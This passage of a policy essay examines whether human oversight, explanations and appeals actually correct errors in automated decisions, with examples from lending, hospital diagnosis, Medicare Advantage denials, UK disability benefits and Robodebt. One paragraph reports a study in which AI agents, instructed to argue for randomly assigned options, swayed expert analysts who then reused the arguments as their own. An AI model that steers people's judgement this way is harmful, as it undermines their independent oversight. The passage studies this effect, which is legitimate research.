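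People with only one available action felt less responsible than people in the other groups. Feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two actions and people with six. The one-action group also made the best decisions in the first nine rounds, because the AI always left the right action available. Participants in all groups could refuse every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. The paper's abstract reports no difference between the groups in how people judged the AI, but its results include a significant difference between people with one action and people with six.

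Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains, but they warn against leaving people with pseudo-choices. In the final round of their study, no available action would have saved the drone, yet people with several actions to choose from felt more responsible than people with one. Some may also have been thinking of earlier crashes, and nobody could get hurt in the simulation. Still, an employer shouldn't take a recruiter's sense of responsibility as evidence that the recruiter has any control.

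### When naming someone creates control

Some people argue that naming a responsible person creates pressure for real control. Someone who expects to take the blame has a reason to demand enough time, better information and a working stop button before agreeing to the role. US aviation law joins responsibility to authority by making the pilot in command both "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and "the final authority" on it.

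Elish draws the opposite lesson from that rule. Courts have consistently held the pilot liable under it, but in an Airbus the flight computers normally overrule any pilot action that would take the plane outside safe limits. Much of the control has moved to the people who design and certify the automation, while the responsibility has stayed with the pilot. She adds that automation has made flying significantly safer, so this mismatch is unfair to pilots but not necessarily worse for passengers.

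Clear responsibilities seem to matter to overseers. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops where psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests and then discussed what they needed. The participants wanted to understand their role and responsibilities, and to contribute something meaningful. But neither these workshops nor the accidents Elish describes show that organisations give people more power after making them responsible.

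The argument is most convincing when the named person has bargaining power. Suppose the employer makes its head of recruitment answerable for wrongful rejections. If she can refuse to deploy the software, the provider and her managers have to satisfy her first. She also needs a budget, because without one she can only ask for more reviewers or a repair. And she needs protection from retaliation, since she could lose her job for refusing a system her managers have already bought.

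If the employer instead gives the same responsibility to a recruiter on a temporary contract, naming him only makes clear whom to blame. He can protect himself by resigning or by keeping quiet about what he sees.

### Testing authority

An organisation can find out whether someone really has the power to stop a system by asking for recent events instead of job descriptions.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
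|---|---|---|
| Who can pause the system? | A named person on duty, with a deputy | A committee that meets monthly |
| When did someone last do so? | A date and a reason | Nobody knows |
| How long did it take? | Eight minutes, according to the log | It depends on when the provider answers |
| What happened to that person? | She is still in her job, and her appraisal doesn't count the pause against her | She moved to other work soon afterwards |
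| Did the last drill succeed? | New decisions stopped and staff took over the urgent cases | There has never been a drill |

The main reason to hold a *stop drill* is that a system may never have been paused because nobody needed to pause it, so its history may not show whether the responsible person can. In the drill, she receives a description of an invented fault and has to halt the system. The organisation should record how long it takes from her decision until the last automated decision goes out, and whether cases already in the queue stop too. It should also check that staff can handle urgent cases by hand and restart the system without losing any.

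The delay matters because the system keeps making decisions until someone stops it. An agency that makes 12,000 decisions a day around the clock makes 500 an hour. If the person in charge needs three hours to find someone at the provider who can switch the system off, it makes another 1,500 decisions. If a new fault makes half of them wrong, the agency makes 750 mistakes after someone has recognised the problem. But a pause makes people wait for decisions, so the agency should hold its drill at a quiet time or on a small part of its cases.

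A successful drill shows that the stop procedure works, but not that anyone would dare to use it on the busiest day of the year, because nobody risks losing a bonus by stopping the system in an exercise. The best evidence of whether someone would is what happened to the last person who stopped the system outside a drill.

Authority over single cases is easier to test. The warehouse employer could take the recruiter's last 20 overrides and check what each applicant received. If five applicants got the rejection email anyway, a quarter of those overrides failed.

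## Whether explanations help anyone detect or contest an error

Reviewers and affected people could both catch more errors if they knew why the software produced its output. Reviewers need an explanation that looks different when the output is wrong, while affected people need one that helps them decide whether to contest the decision, on what grounds and with what evidence.

Suppose a bank lends only if an applicant's total debt repayments would be at most a quarter of her income. A hospital porter who earns €2,800 a month asks for a loan that would cost her €400 a month. The bank's software adds €375 a month for a car loan, which brings her repayments to €775, or 28 percent of her income, so the bank refuses her. But she paid off the car loan last year, and nobody updated the record. Without it, the figure would be 14 percent, and the bank would approve her.

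A loan applicant's refusal letter accurately lists the main factors in the decision as income, existing debts and the amount requested. But a credit officer reviewing the refusal learns almost nothing from the letter, because nearly every refusal under the same lending rule has the same three factors. The applicant assumes that "existing debts" means the credit card she pays off each month, and she does not contest the refusal.

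The officer's problem can be put as a formula. Suppose a share *p* of refusals are wrong, and some feature of the explanation appears in a share *a* of the wrong refusals and a share *b* of the correct ones. Once the officer has seen that feature,

probability that the refusal is wrong = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If an explanation is as likely to appear with a wrong refusal as with a correct one, it doesn't change the probability that the refusal is wrong, however accurate the explanation is. So if 5 percent of refusals are wrong, the probability is still 5 percent after the officer reads the list of factors. Now suppose the officer's screen shows that nobody has confirmed the car loan for 14 months and that no repayments have left the applicant's account in that time. If that pattern occurs in 40 percent of wrong refusals and 2 percent of correct ones, the probability rises to about 51 percent,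 and the officer has a good reason to open the file.

### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have led to a different result. Software typically produces one by searching for a small change in the person's data that would turn the refusal into an approval. For example, the bank could write that it would have approved the loan if the porter's income had been €3,100 a month.

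This is useful to someone whose data are correct, because she knows what to aim for, at least while the bank keeps the same rule. For the porter it is true but misleading, because it leads her to look for another €300 a month to cover a car loan she doesn't have.

The bank could also truthfully write that it would have approved her if the new loan cost €325 a month, or if her other repayments were €300 instead of €375. Only the last of these would make her ask what the €375 was. A counterfactual can expose an error when it concerns the number that is wrong. Someone who earns €3,200 and reads that €3,100 would have been enough knows that the bank has the wrong income. If the counterfactual concerns a different number, the applicant won't see the error unless the bank also lists the values it used and where they came from.

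### Heatmaps and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect reviewers from a bad model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps highlighting the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

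The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. The table shows how much the models changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

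| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps may have helped clinicians a little, but the 2.3-point difference was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have done worse than without any AI.

A heatmap shows which part of an image mattered to the model, but not why. To catch the bias, a clinician had to notice that the heatmap highlighted the bones and work out that the model was responding to age. Heatmaps may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. With heatmaps added, accuracy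 was 88.5 percent, a further increase small enough to be due to chance.

### Rationales written by language models

Language models can give reasons for their recommendations in fluent prose, which most people find easier to read than a heatmap. But the model generates these reasons as text, just as it generates the recommendation, so they are not a record of how it reached that recommendation and can sound plausible even if they had nothing to do with it.

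Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, tested these rationales at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social enterprises. They asked 228 people to decide which of 48 health projects should advance to the next round. Seventy-two of the participants were MIT Solve staff, judges or affiliates, and the rest were students or recent graduates. Each person worked under two of three conditions: alone, with pass-or-fail recommendations from the language model GPT-4, or with both recommendations and written rationales. A timer allowed 2.5 minutes per project.

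GPT-4 recommended passing 42 percent of the projects. People passed 68 percent working alone, 62 percent with recommendations and 57 percent with rationales as well. The rationales had more effect when the reason for rejection was harder to check. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on a factual ground, such as the lack of a prototype, adding a rationale made no significant difference. When the ground was a matter of judgement, such as overall quality, the recommendation raised rejections by 20.3 percentage points on its own and by 31.8 with a rationale. MIT Solve's own people responded much like the students.

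Agreeing with GPT-4 more often would improve decisions if GPT-4 were usually right, so the researchers also assessed the quality of the choices. Their published results differ. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a conference version covering 3,002 decisions, reports that both groups with AI did better than people alone. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version in which only the recommendations without rationales improved quality. Adding rationales did not improve on a bare recommendation in either version. In the newer one, rationales led people to override fewer of GPT-4's mistakes, and so to reject more projects that an expert panel thought should advance.

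Training may protect people when they can check an explanation against something they know. Digital Health Insights reports that in a dermatology study, a language model's explanations often made participants more confident in wrong answers, but trained clinicians were much harder to persuade when an explanation conflicted with their own judgement. Perhaps MIT Solve's experts were no more resistant than the students because nobody can know what is "good enough for a second look" in the way a dermatologist can recognise a rash.

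Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an Anthropic experiment with 50 experienced analysts who used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to evaluate a fictional advice scheme for farms. The researchers had told each agent to argue for one of two reasonable options, chosen at random, on each of four questions of method. The analysts didn't know this and chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. When they had already stated the opposite preference, they switched in 60 percent of cases. Afterwards, 77 percent reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15 percent said the arguments came from AI.

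Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. The experiment also can't show what the arguments alone did, because no group received recommendations without them. It does weaken the case for Kasneci and Kasneci's safeguard from the previous section, that operators justify their decisions in their own words. An operator can write down the machine's reasons and sincerely believe they are her own. About half the analysts who answered a final questionnaire thought their recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

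### When explanations did help

People have been less likely to accept wrong outputs when explanations made checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. When the task was hard, people used the explanations and relied less on wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. When the explanation was hard to understand, they used it less and relied on the AI more. A bonus for correct answers also made people rely less on wrong ones.

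Mazes suit explanations unusually well, because anyone can see whether a proposed route runs through a wall. Nobody can check "overall quality" like that. A bank can make some of its decisions more like a maze, though. If the credit officer can click on "existing debts" and see the car loan, the date of the last confirmation and the missing repayments, she may need half a minute to do what would otherwise take a search through the whole file. The MIT Solve experiment offers some support for this. When GPT-4 gave a factual ground for rejection and a rationale, people who clicked around more overrode it more often. (They chose for themselves how much to click, so the clicking may not have caused the overrides.)

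Making people think first can work better than giving them an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested *cognitive forcing* designs, such as making people wait for the AI's suggestion, ask for it, or make their own decision before seeing it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than showing an explanation did. People who enjoy mental effort benefited most. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so an employer who goes by staff satisfaction might remove them. Deciding first also doesn't always prevent over-reliance, since analysts in the Anthropic experiment did so and still changed their minds.

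Another idea is to give people evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), people who used such a system made no better decisions than people with no AI or with other kinds of AI support. They also took longer than people who had no AI or only recommendations. The system's performance may have been too poor to help anyone.

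Explanations can also lead to too many overrides. In *Why employees trust AI models they don't understand*, Martinez interviews a researcher who studied how a fashion company stocked 186 shops. Employees followed an algorithm they couldn't decipher more often than one they could easily understand. Texas Standard's *AI has a huge trust problem* describes research on hiring in which managers who believed that a system was biased overcorrected, which could make decisions worse. To judge an explanation, an employer therefore has to measure how often employees catch errors and how often they override correct decisions, both with the explanation and without it.

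### Explanations nobody opens

Some reviewers would rather not see an explanation. In an experiment reported in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders with access to an AI's predictions of who would default. If an explanation showed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, they were more likely to override its recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less when these appeared purely financial or left out the borrowers' demographics, so saving effort was probably not their main reason.

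Chan also found that people undervalue explanations that would help them use what they already know. When participants received private information that became more useful in combination with an explanation, the amount they would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6 percent, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. It rose, by 23.7 percent, only when the researchers showed them how the two fitted together. The warehouse employer's recruiter could make the same mistake by not checking which job titles the software failed to recognise, even if he knows that a foreign title means "depot manager". An employer that wants its reviewers to read explanations should display them by default and not pay bonuses that reward ignoring them.

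### What the law entitles people to know

Article 15 of the GDPR lets a person ask an organisation for the data it holds about her. For the solely automated decisions that Article 22 covers, she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". A dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract has settled much of what that phrase means.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a contract to a woman, called CK in court papers, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. In October 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet gave her no further information, the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went back to court.

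The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to disclose, and the Court answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and can contest the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court added that a national court could find it sufficient to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

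Under this ruling, the porter's bank might satisfy its duty to explain with a letter that names the kinds of data it used and adds the €3,100 counterfactual. That letter would not mention the €375. The Court treats checking the accuracy of one's data as a separate right, based on the opening words of Article 15. The porter would have to know to ask for her data as well, and then compare them with her own papers. Organisations normally have a month to answer such a request, so a short deadline for appeals could pass before the bank replies.

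Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law may not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, as Austria's did. Companies therefore can't use secrecy to refuse everything, but a judge who sees the formula in private can't know that an applicant has paid off her car, so applicants should see the values recorded about them even if the formula stays secret.

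The ruling came more than five years after the Austrian court first found in CK's favour. The national court still has to decide her case, as the Court of Justice of the European Union notes in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends the right to explanation to decisions in which a human takes a real part. It covers most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring. If a decision significantly affects a person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision". An employer can't avoid this duty by involving a recruiter in the decision. But "main elements" could mean little more than a list of main factors, and Article 86 applies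 only where other EU law doesn't provide the right. It is also debatable when people can start to use the right, because it depends on a system counting as high-risk. The Digital Omnibus postponed requirements for Annex III systems to December 2027, though Article 86 is not itself among them.

American lenders have a duty that comes closer to what the porter needs. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reminded them that they must give borrowers "specific" and "accurate" reasons for refusing credit, even when AI was involved, according to Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026). The reason "existing debts" would be accurate but hardly specific.

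### Who has to do the work

An explanation helps correct an error only if someone acts on it. The porter has to read the letter, request her data, find the car loan, get proof from the old lender and write to the bank before the deadline. If that takes five hours per person and the same outdated records cause 1,000 wrong refusals, the people refused would need 5,000 hours in total to undo a fault that the bank could fix once.

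Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without Knowing*, criticise the assumption that people who can see into a system can also understand it and hold someone to account. That assumption leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on information, though they may have no power to change anything. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, call a right to explanation a potential "transparency fallacy". They compare it to consent to privacy policies, a formal choice that few people have the time or expertise to use. They put more hope in duties on organisations, such as assessing a system's impact before using it. People short of money, time or fluency in the language of the decision letter are the least able to use an individual right, and a wrong refusal may hurt them most.

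Defenders of transparency can reply that the person who receives an explanation need not be the one who uses it. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit body to complain on their behalf. A trade union and Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers obtain their data, supported the drivers who took Uber and Ola to court in Amsterdam. A debt-advice charity that collected 400 refusal letters might notice that 30 of them cited loans repaid long ago, a pattern no single applicant could see.

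I find this reply convincing only for letters that contain the recorded values, because 400 lists of main factors would show the charity nothing.

 The charity would also need staff to read them, and it would see only the people who came for advice.

### Testing a notice

A bank can test whether its refusal letters help people detect or contest errors by giving the letters to test readers and counting their responses. The readers should resemble the bank's refused applicants, including people who read the language less well. Each reader gets a letter about an anonymised past case, in the bank's real format, along with that applicant's payslips, statements and loan papers, and decides what the applicant should do. Half the letters come from refusals the bank knows were wrong.

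The table gives invented results for two versions of the porter's letter. Each version went to 200 people, 100 of whom had been wrongly refused and 100 correctly refused.

| What readers did | List of main factors | Recorded values, sources and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusal: decided to contest | 22 | 71 |
| Wrong refusal: named the actual error | 9 | 63 |
| Wrong refusal: also attached the right proof | 6 | 55 |
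| Wrong refusal: also filed it correctly and in time | 4 | 48 |
| Correct refusal: decided to contest | 20 | 24 |

With the list of main factors, people contested wrong and correct refusals about equally often, so the letter did not help them tell the two apart. The second version did, and it led to few extra complaints about correct refusals. The separate counts also show at which step people fail. With the second version, 55 readers identified the right error and the right proof but only 48 filed correctly, so a simpler form might help some of the other seven. With 100 readers in each group, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could be due to chance.

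Test readers have the papers in front of them and know that something may be wrong. Someone who has just been refused a loan may be upset, busy or unable to find the proof, so the bank should expect fewer correct filings from real applicants than from test readers. Applicants also have to find the notice before they can read it, and job seekers have had trouble finding the hiring-audit notices that New York City requires. The bank can check the test against its own records by having staff re-examine a random sample of past refusals and counting how many of the wrongly refused applicants wrote back.

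## Whether appeals correct wrong decisions

Suppose the hospital porter finds the old car loan in her bank's records and sends proof that she repaid it. Someone at the bank still has to read her letter, look at her case afresh and approve the new loan while she still needs it. Ideally, the bank also finds out who else has an outdated debt on file. People drop out at every step of an appeal.

| Step | Main loss | Who bears it |
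|---|---|---|
| The person learns of the decision | The notice never arrives, or doesn't mention that she can challenge it | People who have moved, and rejected job applicants |
| She understands it | The reasons are too vague to answer | People who struggle with official language |
| She files in time | The effort is too great or the deadline too short | People who are ill, busy or without help |
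| Someone examines the case afresh | The reviewer repeats the first decision | People whose evidence nobody has read |
| She wins | She can't get the proof | People without papers or an adviser |
| She receives redress | It comes too late to help | People who needed the money or care at once |
| The organisation fixes the cause | It corrects one file and moves on | Everyone with the same error who did not appeal |

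Losses multiply from one step to the next. If 80 percent of the wrongly refused people who reach each of the first six steps get through it, only 26 percent of those wrongly refused end up with a remedy. The organisation may not notice how many people are lost, because it usually starts counting at the third step, when a person first contacts it.

### The denials nobody appealed

Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private health plans for older Americans. For much expensive care, a doctor or hospital must get the insurer's approval in advance, which is called *prior authorisation*. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly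 reversed 80.7 percent of those they reconsidered.

Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the federal data don't record which decisions involved it, so these 4.1 million denials should not all be attributed to AI. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approve or deny using AI, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

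If *a* is the appeal rate and *r* is the reversal rate, then

share of all denials reversed = a × r = 0.115 × 0.807 = 9.3 percent

That is about 380,000 reversals from about 470,000 appeals. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million denials.

A reversal rate of 80.7 percent doesn't mean that four in five denials were wrong, because it describes only the denials that somebody appealed. Let *x* be the share of the unappealed denials that insurers would have reversed if someone had appealed them. Then

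share of denials that would not survive an appeal = ar + (1 − a)x

Nobody knows *x*, and the answer depends almost entirely on it.

| If insurers would have reversed this share of the unappealed denials | then this share of all denials would not have survived an appeal |
|---|---|
| None | 9.3 percent |
| 20 percent | 27.0 percent |
| 40 percent | 44.7 percent |
| 80.7 percent, as with the appealed ones | 80.7 percent |
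| All | 97.8 percent |

*x* may well be below 80.7 percent, because a doctor who knows that a request was weak is unlikely to spend time defending it. But people also give up strong cases because they are ill or don't know what to do, a problem the Medicare Rights Center raises in its call for simpler appeals. An insurer could estimate *x* by having independent doctors re-examine a few hundred randomly chosen denials that were not appealed.

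Even then it would have measured reversals rather than errors. Suppose a hospital forgets to attach a scan, and the insurer denies the request for lack of evidence. The hospital appeals with the scan and wins. The denial may have been right on the evidence the insurer had, though the patient still waited for care she needed. KFF gives missing paperwork as a possible reason for the high reversal rate. Insurers can also wrongly uphold a denial on appeal, so the true error rate could lie outside the range in the table.

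Appeal rates vary widely between insurers. In 2024, members of Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6 percent of denials, while members of CVS's plans appealed 19.9 percent. Kaiser's members won 51 percent of their appeals, so Kaiser reversed fewer than one denial in a hundred. That figure is low partly because so few denials were appealed, so a regulator who counted only reversals might overestimate how accurate Kaiser's decisions were compared with CVS's.

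### Care after a hospital stay

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026 by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests to move patients into skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. Delay is especially harmful for these patients. In June 2024, 19 insurers together denied 12 percent of the requests. Patients and providers appealed 18 percent of the denials and won 95 percent of those appeals.

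NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, handled half of all the requests. It denied 14 percent, compared with 11 percent for insurers that decided requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97 percent of its denials on appeal. NaviHealth's case managers reportedly had to keep patients' stays close to its software's predictions, but these decisions were about whether to admit patients, not how long they stayed, so the figures don't show that the software caused the denials.

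KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) presents these figures alongside the inspector general's results for two more expensive kinds of care. The last two columns below show the formula's result for each.

| Type of care | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Lowest possible share that would not survive an appeal | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
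| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

The gap between the lowest and highest shares equals the share of denials that nobody appealed, so it narrows when more people appeal. Long-term care hospitals had the lowest reversal rate of the three, at 13 percent. But insurers denied 65 percent of requests for them, compared with 12 percent for nursing facilities, so the lower reversal rate may still mean more patients wrongly turned away.

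The insurers' trade association, AHIP, objected that the inspector general had not examined why insurers denied the requests. Connole (2026), in *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*, quotes its complaint that the reports left out common reasons for reversal, such as a provider sending information missing from the first request. The inspector general partly concedes the point for the expensive kinds of care, where HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) reports that investigators could not tell from the data how many denials were inappropriate. But HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests* found that reversal rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14 percent at one insurer to 86 percent at another, and missing documents don't obviously explain that difference.

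KFF suggests another reason why insurers reverse so many denials. If an insurer upholds a denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's published quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to grant those it receives rather than risk losing at the next stage. Reversals would then depend partly on the insurer's concern for its rating, and they would go to people with the energy to appeal.

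Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told Connole that insurers should have to explain each reversal. The explanations would show which denials were wrong from the start and which followed a coding error or a change in the patient's condition. She also said that older people with cognitive decline have difficulty appealing, and that the work may fall to relatives already dealing with a medical crisis.

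Patients who win an appeal still lose the time they spent waiting for the decision. Patients usually wait in hospital, often for five or six days, which exposes them to infections and falls. Many also owe a daily charge for the stay.

### Why the 2025 figures look lower

KFF found a Medicare Advantage reversal rate of 67 percent for 2025. It calculated this rate differently from the earlier one, so the difference between them is not evidence that insurers became stricter on appeal or made better first decisions.

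The 2024 figure covers all Medicare Advantage insurers and pools their appeals. For 2025, KFF collected the percentages the six largest insurers had posted on their websites, counted only standard, non-urgent requests, and weighted each percentage by the insurer's enrollment. KFF could not pool the appeals because insurers don't have to publish how many they receive.

The weighting alone can change the overall reversal rate substantially. Suppose two insurers have a million members each. One reverses 90 percent of its 10,000 appeals, and the other reverses 40 percent of its 1,000. Pooling the appeals gives a reversal rate of 85 percent, while weighting the insurers' rates by membership gives 65 percent for the same decisions.

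The 2025 data are more useful for comparing programmes. Insurers reversed 47 percent of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43 percent in the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplace. Neither programme automatically sends upheld denials to an independent reviewer, as Medicare Advantage does. The inspector general has suggested that this automatic review may lead Medicare Advantage insurers to examine first appeals more closely, which would help explain their higher reversal rate. The programmes also cover different patients and treatments, so the comparison is only suggestive.

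### The UK's 80 percent measure

An organisation can give an internal review to everyone who asks and still correct few wrong decisions if it wants its first decisions to stand. In Britain, a person who disagrees with a decision on a disability benefit must ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to look at it again, a step called *mandatory reconsideration*, before appealing to an independent tribunal.

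In May 2017 the DWP disclosed a performance measure for reconsiderations under which "80% of the original decisions are to be upheld". The Independent's *Department for Work and Pensions 'has outrageous target'* reported this as a target for turning people down. Parliament's Work and Pensions Committee had heard that staff were under pressure to "turn out numbers" and that reconsiderations "rubber stamp" the first decision, according to a committee statement in Disability Rights UK's *Victory for claimants as Government agrees to reform PIP & ESA process*.

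Anyone who treats the share of decisions upheld as a target has a reason to leave mistakes uncorrected. Suppose 1,000 people ask for reconsideration and 400 of the decisions are wrong. Staff can reach a target of 800 upheld decisions only by leaving at least 200 wrong ones in place.

The department denied that it had ever had a target. In *Social Security Benefits*, Buscombe (2018) answered for the government in the House of Lords. She called the 80 percent an internal measurement that showed where the quality of first decisions might be too low, and said the department had stopped using it because of the confusion it had caused. Her explanation is coherent, since a department that makes good first decisions should have to change few of them, but a department whose reviewers change nothing gets the same score.

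Staff upheld 87.5 percent of decisions in the year to March 2017, well above 80, so the measure may not have changed many outcomes. Dropping it did not transform reconsideration either. A witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that in 2019, a year after dropping the measure, the department changed about 23 percent of awards for one disability benefit, Personal Independence Payment (PIP), at this stage. By 2021 the share was about 52 percent. Another witness told Parliament that the department had begun to gather evidence proactively during reconsideration. If that helped cause the rise, reviewers had previously lacked information.

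More recent figures are lower. According to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), 28 percent of PIP reconsiderations between May 2021 and April 2026 changed the award. Of the people who completed a reconsideration of a first decision, 34 percent appealed. The department conceded 19 percent of those appeals before the hearing, so those people had to start a tribunal case to get a result the department could have given them earlier.

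Tribunals overturned 3 percent of all first PIP decisions made after an assessment between 2021 and 2025. Benefits and Work's *More PIP appeals fail as waiting list quadruples in 4 years* reports that 63 percent of PIP appeals succeeded in July to September 2025. The figures are compatible because the first counts everyone who received a decision, while the second counts only those who got as far as the tribunal. A department could cite the first as evidence of accuracy, and a claimants' group could cite the second in reply, but neither figure measures the share of all decisions that were wrong.

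(PIP decisions come from human case managers who use health professionals' assessments. They belong here because an internal appeal against software can fail in the same way.)

The think tank Policy Exchange doubts that reversals reveal mistakes. Its paper *Lapse of Judgment?* argues that the appeals process has become a parallel assessment system, in which people routinely introduce new evidence and tribunals decide eligibility again. Insurers make the same argument about missing paperwork. If new evidence explains the reversals, the first decision-maker is less to blame, but the department could probably avoid many appeals by asking for that evidence sooner.

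### Robodebt: winning without changing anything

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, people won their appeals, but the method that had harmed them stayed in use. The scheme compared the income welfare recipients had declared with their annual income in tax records. It estimated their fortnightly earnings by dividing the annual figure evenly across the year, and automatically issued debt notices based on these estimates.

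Averaging annual income across fortnights, a calculation that involves no machine learning, fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when he correctly claims benefits. His annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Using that average for the fortnights when he had no income makes it appear that he received too much in benefits. The government planned to apply its matching process to some 866,857 cases, according to extracts from the official inquiry that Self-Employed Australia republished.

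Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, who had worked at the tribunal for decades, began ruling that the debts could not be legally enforced. The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports his findings that averaging was not strong enough evidence of a debt, and that recipients did not have to supply payslips to avoid one. Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that replaced the one responsible for the scheme, told parliament in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the tribunal had questioned the legal basis for averaging from 2016.

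The department normally appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy, Carney said, but it never appealed the rulings that a robodebt had no legal basis. Those first-tier rulings were not public, but a loss on appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have been. By accepting individual losses, the department could cancel one person's debt and keep sending notices to everyone else. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, reports that the royal commission later found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

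The manager of the department's appeals branch told the commission that she had not read a key 2017 ruling. She said her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (*Official never read key robodebt ruling*, The New Daily, 2023), or about 33 per person. The staff no doubt had other work, but the branch needed only one person to read the rulings against averaging and a senior official who was required to respond to them.

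Averaging continued until November 2019, when a Federal Court case led the government to concede that the practice was unlawful. In its response to the commission, the Australian Government agreed that institutional checks should have stopped the scheme long before the court did. The commission recommended publishing tribunal decisions on social security and creating a system to alert departments to significant ones. Publication would let lawyers use rulings won in other cases, but it would not by itself oblige the department to apply those rulings to people who hadn't appealed.

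### What a right to contest can require

The GDPR gives people a right to contest solely automated decisions but specifies little about how the right should work. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban compare ways to design such a right. A law can set precise rules, such as a deadline and a list of steps, or a broad standard of fairness. It can also cover only procedure or define which decisions count as wrong. They treat the GDPR's right as a procedural standard, which leaves much of the design to the organisation whose decision is being challenged.

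One contrasting example is the US Fair Credit Billing Act, which covers disputed credit card charges. The Act defines what counts as a billing error, sets deadlines for investigating it and forbids the lender to collect the disputed amount in the meantime, so a cardholder doesn't have to work out what a fair process would look like. Precise rules suit errors that people can define in advance, such as a charge for goods that never arrived, but they would be harder to write for a hiring score.

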